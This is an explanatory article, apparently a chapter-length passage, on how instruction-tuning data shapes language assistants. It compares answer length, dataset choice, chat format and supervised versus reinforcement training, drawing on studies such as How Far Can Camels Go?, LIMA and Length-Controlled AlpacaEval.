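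The advantage of Self-Instruct's requests may also depend on the base model, since other researchers got a much weaker assistant when they tuned LLaMA on the same data. Other experiments have trained models on the answers alone, without the requests.

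## Did the academic collections teach the wrong kinds of answer?

Most answers in the academic collections are labels, names, short phrases or single sentences. A model trained to reproduce them might understand a request for advice and still reply in five words. The best test would keep the requests the same and change only the answers. Wang and colleagues' *How Far Can Camels Go?* compares twelve instruction datasets, including a pair that comes very close to this.

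### Twelve datasets on one base model

The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on each dataset for two passes over the data, using the same chat format and only supervised fine-tuning. They used a sample of just 100,000 examples from the Flan Collection, which they call Flan V2, because it was so much larger than the other datasets.

They measured open-ended ability with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that includes the 252 user-style instructions from Self-Instruct. GPT-4 chose between each model's answer and one from text-davinci-003, a late InstructGPT model. ChatGPT won 83.6% of its comparisons. The table lists the datasets from shortest to longest average answer, with scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU for comparison.

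| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | An earlier OpenAI model | 24 | 8.4% | 46.4 |
| Self-Instruct | Untuned GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0% | 30.4 |
| Flan V2 | Existing research datasets | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing research datasets | 39 | 4.2% | 49.7 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, in conversation with itself | 53 | 21.9% | 43.7 |
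| CoT | Research datasets, with reasoning written by people | 53 | 6.0% | 44.2 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | text-davinci-003 | 68 | 15.8% | 42.5 |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

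Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score of the twelve and the worst win rate. Training on this academic data raised LLaMA's MMLU score by eight points, from 42.3, but the tuned model still rarely beat text-davinci-003 on open-ended requests.

Datasets with longer answers generally had higher win rates. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. But length can't be the whole explanation. CoT and Baize have the same average answer length, yet Baize's win rate was more than three times as high. CoT consists of research questions with the reasoning written out, while Baize consists of conversations.

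LLaMA trained on the Self-Instruct data won only 5.0% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, so varied requests did not make up for short and often wrong answers. GPT-3 had looked much better after training on the same data, but that test counted acceptable answers, and an acceptable answer can still lose to a better one. LLaMA's exam score also fell by 12 points after the training, so the data seem to have harmed the model.

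A second experiment found the same split between exams and conversation. *QLoRA* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on eight datasets by training a small number of added parameters on top of a compressed model. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 chatbot prompts on a ten-point scale, and the paper reported each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. At 13 billion parameters, the model tuned on Flan V2 scored 47%, the one tuned on Alpaca 69%, and the one tuned on a selection of Open Assistant conversations 90%. Flan V2 again gave the best MMLU score, but even at 65 billion parameters it reached only 48% on the chatbot prompts.

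### The same requests with different answers

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca each contain 52,002 examples. Wang and colleagues confirm in an appendix that GPT4-Alpaca uses Alpaca's inputs and replaces the answers with ones written by GPT-4. The average prompt is 27.8 tokens long in one dataset and 28.0 in the other, so any difference between the requests is tiny.

Replacing the answers raised the larger model's win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 21.4% to 57.3%. The larger model's exam score rose only from 45.0 to 46.9. The same requests can therefore produce a weak assistant or a fairly strong one, depending on the answers.

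The new answers were two and a half times as long as the old ones and came from a more capable model, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of capability. Two features of the test probably also exaggerate the gain. First, Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the opponent in every comparison, and a model trained to imitate its opponent is unlikely to win more than half the time. Second, GPT-4 was judging a model trained on GPT-4's own writing, and model judges tend to favor text in their own style, as Ye, Kim and colleagues note in *FLASK* (2023). Open Assistant is a useful check on this second problem, because people wrote its answers and the model trained on them still won 58.1% of the time.

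Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate scores for twelve skills, such as factuality, completeness and readability. GPT4-Alpaca scored higher than Alpaca on all twelve, even conciseness. The judge was again GPT-4, so this result has the same possible bias toward GPT-4's style.

Neither Alpaca nor GPT4-Alpaca contains academic requests. The exact equivalent for FLAN would be to keep its instructions and write longer answers, which Ye and colleagues suggest as future work. Open-Orca, which adds explanations to FLAN's answers, is data of this kind. But many FLAN prompts list the permitted replies, so a long answer would not follow the instructions.

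### How short answers teach a model to stop

A language model generates text until it produces a special end marker, at which point the software stops. In supervised fine-tuning, the target usually includes this marker. If the target is the word "Yes", the model learns to write "Yes" and then immediately the marker, so half of the loss terms for that example train it to stop.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model ignored the request and stopped with the same probability after every token. To match Flan V2's average of 31 tokens, it would have to stop with probability 1/31. Its chance of writing more than 200 tokens, roughly the length of a short email, would then be $(30/31)^{200}$, or about 0.14%. With ShareGPT's average of 358 tokens, the chance would be $(357/358)^{200}$, or about 57%.

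Real models do take the request into account, and a model that has learned to translate paragraphs won't stop after one word. But when a request is unlike any in the training data, the model has to rely on what it has learned about answers in general. If nearly all the answers it trained on were short, it will probably stop early. This would explain why Google's researchers had to set a minimum length to get FLAN to write a story about a carrot.

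Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, tuned LLaMA-2 on several datasets and found that models trained on longer answers wrote longer answers. *FLASK* offers more telling evidence because it separates a tendency to write short answers from being unable to do the task. Ye and colleagues tested the tuned LLaMA models released by Wang's team on 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets. The Flan V2 model did worse than the others on most skills, but it did about as well on instructions whose reference answer was shorter than five words. Ye and colleagues conclude that its low scores come from a failure to write long answers, not from a lack of ability.

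The same paper has some evidence against blaming the requests. The researchers took 200 examples from each training set and labeled the skills each instruction required. Flan V2 and ShareGPT had similar proportions of the different skills, although Flan V2 gave the lowest win rate in the twelve-dataset test and ShareGPT the highest. However, the labels are very broad. Classifying a film review and improving a cover letter may both require "comprehension". ShareGPT also had more programming and harder instructions.

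### Does the judge simply reward long answers?

The comparison of twelve datasets has an obvious weakness, because the Flan V2 model may have lost only through GPT-4's preference for long answers. People might have been happy with the model's short ones. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues also built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more different tokens, and its results accounted for 91% of the variation between models in GPT-4's win rates.

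The correlation alone can't settle this, because a list of five ideas has more distinct tokens than a single idea, and someone who asked for ideas would be right to prefer the list. We also need to know whether people share GPT-4's preference.

#### What people preferred

Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students to rate answers to 332 instructions, but none of the answers came from models trained on a single dataset. The most relevant comparison is between two 65-billion-parameter models, one trained on a mixture of Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant, and the other on the same mixture plus ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and CodeAlpaca, whose answers came from OpenAI's models. The raters clearly preferred the second model, as GPT-4 did.

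GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second mixture a higher win rate (48.6%) than the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the first (43.4%), but the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. So GPT-4 can undervalue a model whose answers are correct but plain, which would put any model trained on academic data at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's labelers and the Self-Instruct team also rated the academic models clearly worse, but not as bad as a win rate of 3% or 4% suggests.

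Other researchers have tested longer training answers with human judges. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Human evaluators, told not to consider length, preferred this model to one trained on all 52,000 examples in 71% of 425 judgments. Text-davinci-003 had written all the Alpaca answers, so the long ones did not come from a better model. Nor were they unusually good, since GPT-3.5 had given most of them middling marks for quality. But selecting examples by answer length also changed the kinds of requests in the training data.

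*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a similar experiment and looks at why the longer answers won. The researchers inspected 50 cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long answers. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. A human annotator also found the detailed answer more helpful in all 33, so the preference for detail is not limited to model judges.

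#### Correcting for length

Instead of asking people, one can estimate how GPT-4 would have judged if the answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this with a regression. They fit the judge's choices to a formula that, slightly simplified, is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(a + b \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell - \ell_0}{s}\right) + c\,d_x\right)$$

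Here $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are the lengths of that answer and the opponent's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The number $a$ stands for the model's general strength, $b$ for the effect of length, and $c\,d_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$. As in the reward model's loss, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

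For example, suppose $a = -1$, $b = 0.8$ and the difficulty term is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation shorter than the opponent's, its length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(-1) \approx -0.61$, and its chance of winning is $\sigma(-1.61) \approx 17\%$. Without the length term, the chance is $\sigma(-1) \approx 27\%$.

The correction makes the test harder to manipulate. Before it, one version of GPT-4 scored from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked it to be concise or detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

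Correcting for length raised the win rate of Alpaca's 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4 Turbo from 2.6% to 5.9%, which still left it near the bottom. In the Elo points used earlier, its deficit shrank from about 630 to about 480, so short answers explain roughly a quarter of the original gap. None of the six models in this test was trained mainly on FLAN, and such a model's answers would probably have needed a larger correction. But ShareGPT's lead over Flan V2 in the twelve-dataset test converts to about 740 points, and the correction would have to be about five times as large as Alpaca's to remove it.

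Correcting a model judge's scores for length can also go too far and move them further from human preferences. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares human and model judgments of different versions of GPT-4's answers. People preferred the concise version to the standard opponent's answer 10.8% of the time. The model judge's score for that version was 16.0% before the length correction and 35.2% after it. People preferred the detailed version 61.6% of the time, and the correction moved the judge's score from 65.8% to 54.1%.

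Even with these methods, GPT-4 is not a dependable judge of a single answer. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) measured how often it ranked pairs of answers the same way people did, counting ties. On English tasks with long answers, it agreed with people 58% of the time when it had a reference answer and 50% when it did not. AlpacaEval does not give the judge a correct answer. Averages over 805 instructions are steadier than single judgments, so the large gaps between datasets are probably real, but differences of a few points may not be.

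#### The cost of long answers

Longer training answers can also make a model less truthful. Ghosh and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long answers, many of them from internet forums. The model learned to write long answers even on subjects it had little information about, and it padded them with invented facts. The researchers then had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and trained a second model on the shortened versions. Four experts compared the two models and found that the second made up facts much less often. Its answers had less depth but scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness.

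So the longest answer is not always the best. LIMA's simplified answers, unlike bare labels, are still written for the person who asked.

### Flan-T5 before and after training on longer answers

If FLAN's short answers only taught the model to stop early, some further training on ordinary answers should correct this. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two 11-billion-parameter models, Flan-T5 and Flan-Alpaca, which is Flan-T5 further tuned on the Alpaca data.

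To test writing, the researchers wrote 200 prompts for informative, professional, argumentative and creative texts. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence. The problem-solving tests were mostly academic benchmarks, including MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and the reading test DROP.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | DROP | Relevance of writing | Coherence of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
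| Flan-T5 | 54.5 | 43.9 | 67.2 | 2.58 | 3.15 |
| Flan-Alpaca | 50.9 | 23.3 | 62.3 | 3.51 | 3.46 |
| ChatGPT | 70.0 | 49.5 | 64.1 | 3.78 | 3.93 |

Flan-T5 beat ChatGPT on DROP, partly because FLAN's training data include it, and was not far behind on BIG-Bench Hard. But it produced the worst writing of the five models tested. Asked to assess the view that ethical concerns should not constrain scientific research, Flan-T5 began, "The state has a duty to protect the public", added one more sentence about consent, and stopped. Flan-Alpaca wrote a somewhat muddled paragraph that described both sides, and ChatGPT wrote a full essay.

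After the extra training, Flan-T5's relevance score rose most of the way to ChatGPT's, so the model could evidently produce longer and more fitting answers once it had examples of them. But the same training cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard by almost half, to below that of T5 before any instruction tuning.

Chia and colleagues attribute the better writing to the greater variety of the Alpaca instructions. The Alpaca answers are at least as plausible a cause, since this training changed both the instructions and the answers. The study's scoring guide also favors longer answers, because a text must cover the prompt in depth to earn a high mark for relevance. Flan-T5's coherence score, which depends less on length, was only 0.31 points lower than Flan-Alpaca's.

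In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding academic data to LLaMA's conversational training lowered its win rate against text-davinci-003 but raised its benchmark scores. LLaMA trained on Open Assistant alone won 58.1% of its comparisons. When the researchers added Flan V2, CoT and Dolly to the training data, it won 35.0%. The added data raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 15.0 to 38.5 and its MMLU score from 43.3 to 50.2.

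Open Assistant supplied only about 14% of the examples in that mixture, so a fairly small share of full-length answers was enough to raise the win rate far above Flan V2's 3.2%, though not enough to cancel the effect of the short answers.

### Training on answers without any requests

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) test the importance of answers by removing the requests entirely, a method they call response tuning. In ordinary tuning, the model reads a user marker, a request and an assistant marker, then learns to produce the answer. In response tuning, it reads only the assistant marker before the answer. The loss is the same, so the model still learns what answers look like, but nothing in the training connects an answer with a request.

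The researchers tried this on four base models from 2024 with the answers from Alpaca (rewritten by GPT-4), Dolly and LIMA. They then gave the models ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. The table shows how often human evaluators found the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 acceptable, and how often they preferred each version in direct comparisons.

| Source of answers | Acceptable, trained with requests | Acceptable, trained without | Preferred with requests | Tie | Preferred without |
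|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99% | 97% | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| Dolly | 96% | 87% | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| LIMA | 93% | 87% | 13% | 82% | 5% |

Without tuning, 95% of the model's answers were unacceptable. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what an assistant's answers look like. The model must already have been able to match a request with a suitable reply, perhaps from pretraining on question-and-answer sites.

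The requests still helped. With the correction for length, GPT-4 preferred the models trained with requests about 60% of the time. An and colleagues read the cases those models won and found that the winning answers often had a format better suited to the request. Seeing requests and answers together seems to teach a model when to write a list, a paragraph or a single word.

The finding fits the idea that FLAN's answers were a large part of its problem. If tuning mainly shows a base model what kind of text to produce, a model tuned on labels and short phrases will write the same. This is an inference, though, because An and colleagues did not try response tuning with academic answers.

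It may also apply less well to the base models of 2021. FLAN's scores fell much further when Google's researchers removed the instructions from its training data. Newer base models were trained on far more text, including more conversations with chatbots. After response tuning in the 2024 experiments, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave acceptable answers 84% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter version 90%. This suggests that larger models with more pretraining have less need for requests in their tuning data.

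LLaMA, which is newer than FLAN's models but older than these, already depended less on instructions. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reports tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on Super-NaturalInstructions. Simplifying the task definitions until they specified little except the kind of output lowered the scores by only about three points. On academic tasks, much of LLaMA's improvement from instruction tuning may therefore have come from learning the set of outputs that the tests accept, and a user's request for advice has no such set.

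## Did the chat format make the difference?

FLAN and T0 respond to a single instruction, while ChatGPT holds a conversation. People often call this difference the chat format, which can mean markers in the training text that show who is speaking, training on multi-turn conversations, or a chat window that anyone can open in a browser.

Some experiments support training on conversations, mostly as a way to improve replies to follow-up messages. A model trained on academic data still performed poorly with chat markers added. The chat window probably contributed a lot to ChatGPT's popularity, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates its effect from the model's.

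### Markers for who is speaking

A language model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, so something in the string has to show where the user stops and the assistant starts. Wang and colleagues put one marker before each user message, another before each answer, and a third at the end of each answer to make the model stop there. They converted all twelve of their datasets in this way, including Flan V2. The entailment question about the singer Joey Heindle would become:

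| Piece of the training text, in order | Covered by the loss? |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| The paragraph about Heindle, the question and the three options | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| "Yes" | Yes |
| End marker | Yes |

A model trained on Flan V2 in a chat format still learns to write "Yes" and stop. LLaMA trained this way won only 3.2% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while LLaMA trained on ShareGPT with the same chat markers won 70.5%, so the format can't explain the gap between them.

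The experiment had no version without markers, so they may still help a little. If nothing marks where the request ends, a base model may extend the request instead of answering it. But T0 didn't have this problem, because it was built on T5, which handles the request and the answer in separate networks.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations

In a conversation, the model also has to use earlier messages. If the user's messages are $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and the assistant's answers are $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the supervised loss becomes

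$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Suppose the user's second message is "make it shorter". The model can predict a good second answer $y_2$ only by using its first answer $y_1$. A FLAN example ends at $y_1$, so FLAN's tuning did not train the model to revise an earlier answer.

OpenAI had trainers write both sides of conversations, the user's and the assistant's, with model-suggested replies to consult. It then converted the InstructGPT data to dialogue and mixed it with the new conversations. The conversion presumably made each prompt a user message and each demonstration a reply, much as Wang and colleagues did with the academic data.

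To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated several alternatives. Trainers ranked these, so they judged each reply as part of a conversation. OpenAI ran this process several times.

OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many conversations it used or how ChatGPT would have performed without them. Liam Fedus, the OpenAI scientist who credited the conversational data with a large improvement, also told MIT Technology Review that the team had "tuned the training process a bit".

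In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman suggested a reason for the improvement. The earlier instruction models had to complete a text helpfully, and Schulman said this goal confused both the model and the labelers. With chat, labelers had an intuitive sense of what a "helpful robot" should be like. The resulting model had a more coherent personality and a better idea of its own limitations.

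If Schulman is right, the chat format helped partly because the people producing the data wrote and chose better answers when they pictured a conversation. Putting chat markers around FLAN's existing labels would not reproduce that benefit.

### Adding 30 conversations to LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) more directly tested the effect of training on conversations. They tuned one copy of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 single requests with full-length answers, and another on the same examples plus 30 conversations. They wrote ten of these themselves and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then held ten live conversations with each model, based on the same prompts, and graded every reply.

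| | Single requests only | With 30 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

The model trained with conversations did significantly better in seven of the ten chats and tied in the other three. The other model failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges in six of its ten chats. In one published chat, the user asked the other model to turn an answer about time travel into a fictional essay, and it began by repeating the answer almost word for word. The model trained with conversations wrote a new story about landing in ancient Egypt.

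The test covered only ten conversations, and the researchers did the grading themselves. But the two training sets differed only in the 30 conversations, and the drop in failures from about 36% to 2% is hard to attribute to chance. The model trained without them could already refer back to earlier messages to some extent, so LLaMA had probably learned part of this skill in pretraining.

Training on conversations seems to matter much less for answering a single request. Baize averages 3.1 exchanges per conversation and ShareGPT 3.2, but the model that Wang and colleagues trained on ShareGPT had more than three times the win rate of the one trained on Baize. GPT4-Alpaca has no conversations, and the model trained on it came close to the ShareGPT model. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which scores one answer per instruction and so doesn't measure how well a model handles follow-ups.

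### Anthropic's prompted assistant

Sample conversations can also change a base model's behavior without any tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), two months after T0 appeared. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text, about 4,600 words long, before each real conversation, and the base model continued the pattern with another helpful reply. An ordinary text label for the human's next turn served as the stop signal, so the format didn't need special tokens.

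Contractors asked the models for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In about 6,000 comparisons, the models' ratings rose steadily with size from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters. The 52-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the 13-billion one. The researchers attributed this to the contractors having little training and a reason to work fast. A shorter prompt with one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt.

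Askell and colleagues didn't have the contractors compare the prompted models with unprompted ones, because the unprompted ones probably wouldn't have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place. But the researchers also wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and the prompt significantly improved the models' ability to pick the better one.

The prompt used up much of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were present, a method they call context distillation:

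$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the copy, without the prompt, assigns the same probabilities as the original with it. Training the copy this way differs from fine-tuning it on the prompt itself. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model given it as context predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it predicts more lists like it. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the copy only about 53% of the time, so the copy kept most of the prompt's effect.

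By the end of 2021, a base model could act as a basic assistant without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, although Askell and colleagues say their models made things up. The conversational form can't fully explain this, because the prompt also contained suitable requests and full-length answers. Fourteen conversations built from FLAN's questions and labels would have had the same form, but a base model would probably have continued them with more labels.

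### Conversations for a FLAN-style model

Google trained a chatbot, LaMDA, from the base model it used for FLAN. Schulman told Patel that such models were really good at chat, but that the published examples mostly showed the model playing a persona for fun rather than doing practical work like restructuring a user's code. This is a competitor's impression from reading papers, but it suggests that training on conversations doesn't produce an assistant unless the people in them are asking for help.

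In April 2023, LMSYS tried adding such conversations to a FLAN-style model. Its *FastChat-T5 Model Card* describes training the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 for three passes on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. LMSYS treated each ChatGPT reply as an answer and everything before it as the question. A conversation with three replies gives three training examples, and the third "question" includes the first two exchanges. In this form, the conversations fit T5's two-network design without any change.

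FastChat-T5 shows that a FLAN-tuned model can be turned into a chatbot, but not how much the conversations helped. LMSYS's model card mentions a preliminary evaluation in which GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions, but it gives no scores from before and after the extra training. The new data also included real users' requests and ChatGPT's much longer answers, which could also have helped. A fair test would train a second Flan-T5 on the same questions and answers with the earlier messages removed.

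Flan-Alpaca's extra training consisted entirely of single requests, and its writing still improved greatly. This suggests that a FLAN-style model doesn't need to train on conversations to write better, though it might need them to handle follow-up messages well.

### Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022 and ChatGPT two days later. Both came from the GPT-3.5 series. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model based on human comparisons, as it did ChatGPT. But developers paid to use text-davinci-003 through the API, while ChatGPT was free and had a chat window.

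Text-davinci-003 already wrote the kind of answers people associate with ChatGPT. In an example from The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), a user asks which software frameworks could run a web application, and the model returns a numbered list with the advantages and drawbacks of each. It was also wordy, averaging 42 words when Scale AI asked it for one-sentence summaries.

OpenAI's Jan Leike described text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in almost the same terms. When text-davinci-003 launched, he said it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, The Decoder reported. Three months later he told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, but that OpenAI had made it better suited to what people wanted to do. Schulman added that ChatGPT inferred a user's intention more readily, and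 that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth".

Schulman later told Patel that putting a "chat wrapper" on an earlier OpenAI model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. A chat wrapper is a program that stores the conversation and sends it to the model with each new message. He was referring to an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning that OpenAI had released a little before ChatGPT, which must be text-davinci-003. Schulman remembered it as good at writing and poetry but worse at getting facts right and knowing its limitations.

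By this account, the chat window could have accounted for most of the experience of using ChatGPT, and training on dialogue made it more reliable. The account is an informed guess made a year and a half after the launch. Before the launch, OpenAI's limited tests had found ChatGPT only a bit more factual and safe than other models. The company's announcement gives no win rate for ChatGPT against text-davinci-003, with or without a wrapper.

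### Popularity and usefulness

OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Leike said months later that the team still didn't understand why it had gone viral.

Testers' reactions before the launch were mixed. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot and "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". The Verge (2024) reports that, as Fedus remembered it, about 10% of early testers used it every day. It also reports that two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. If this was the same group, 10% would be three or four people.

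Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT became popular because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps made things up just rarely enough to be acceptable. People then learned from one another what it could do. Ease of use and word of mouth can make a model popular without making its answers any better, so a million users in five days is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers were much better than text-davinci-003's.

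A chat window would have helped FLAN and T0 even less. A user could have asked Flan-T5 to continue its two-sentence essay on ethics in science, but the model had been trained on few examples with follow-up messages.

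## Can supervised training alone make an assistant?

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were both trained with reinforcement learning, so neither can show whether an assistant needs it. Two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, are more useful because OpenAI tuned them with supervised training instead. For much of 2022, many researchers who used these two models thought they had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

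### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

Researchers commonly mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model. Some blamed RLHF for its odd behavior, such as returning the same few answers no matter how many times they asked. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's January 2022 announcement explained RLHF in the main text and used the name InstructGPT for both the RLHF models and the API's new default models. OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that the deployed models were trained with a slightly different method, which it promised to describe later.

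In late 2022, a researcher who had made this mistake published a correction, and OpenAI released an index of its models and their training methods. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entry for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned this model on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, a method it called FeedME. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) expands the name as "Feedback Made Easy" and reports that OpenAI also used the method for text-davinci-001.

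FeedME uses human feedback without reinforcement learning. Its loss is the ordinary supervised loss with a filter:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} w(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $w(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration or has a rating of 7, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a labeler rates four answers 7, 6, 4 and 2. FeedME trains the model to copy the first and discards the other three, so the model learns nothing from the labeler's preference for the second answer over the fourth. InstructGPT would have used all six pairs of answers to train its reward model. With FeedME, nobody scores the new model's answers during training, and the model never gets a signal about what to avoid.

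Jan Leike said that the highly rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, but OpenAI didn't say how it trained those models. If it used PPO on some of them, text-davinci-002 learned partly by copying the results of reinforcement learning.

In the Self-Instruct test, text-davinci-001 gave acceptable answers to 69% of the user-style instructions, each a single request, without any reinforcement learning of its own. But the index shows that this model had learned from highly rated model answers as well as demonstrations, so the result doesn't measure the effect of demonstrations alone.

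### LIMA's 1,000 examples

LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") is a stronger test. Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model using only supervised fine-tuning, on 1,000 examples that they had chosen or written to resemble requests to a helpful assistant. They later added 30 conversations to the training data.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
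| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

The researchers wanted varied requests but answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, they took only top answers with a score of at least 10. They dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question first.

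By Ouyang and colleagues' counts, FLAN had about 1,200 times as many examples as LIMA, and the largest T0 collection had about 96,000 times as many. The difference is smaller in tokens, because LIMA's answers average about 685 tokens, compared with 31 in the Flan V2 sample. LIMA's researchers kept a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass over roughly 750,000 tokens of data, so it had processed at most about 7.5 million tokens, compared with about 246 million in FLAN's tuning.

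Fifty of LIMA's examples came from an academic collection. The researchers picked tasks that involve writing, such as summarizing and paraphrasing, and edited some of the answers to match the rest of the data. These academic tasks made up 5% of the data and evidently did not prevent the model from becoming an assistant.

#### How people rated LIMA

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial models on 300 prompts. Some of the prompts came from Reddit, and researchers who had not written training prompts wrote the rest.

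| Opponent | LIMA preferred or tied | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Google's Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

The middle column includes ties, so LIMA beat GPT-4 less than 43% of the time. It did beat text-davinci-003 more often than it lost, but this doesn't show that 1,000 good examples are better than reinforcement learning, because the two also had different base models. LIMA might have done even better with reinforcement learning added.

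The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled. Zhou and colleagues tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that they used for LIMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. Both models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the difference must come mainly from the data. LIMA's answers were also much longer, which may have influenced the crowd workers.

The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 adequate, and said 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, they rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures. When asked to order a pizza, for example, LIMA explained how to use the restaurant's website and said it didn't have the user's credit card details.

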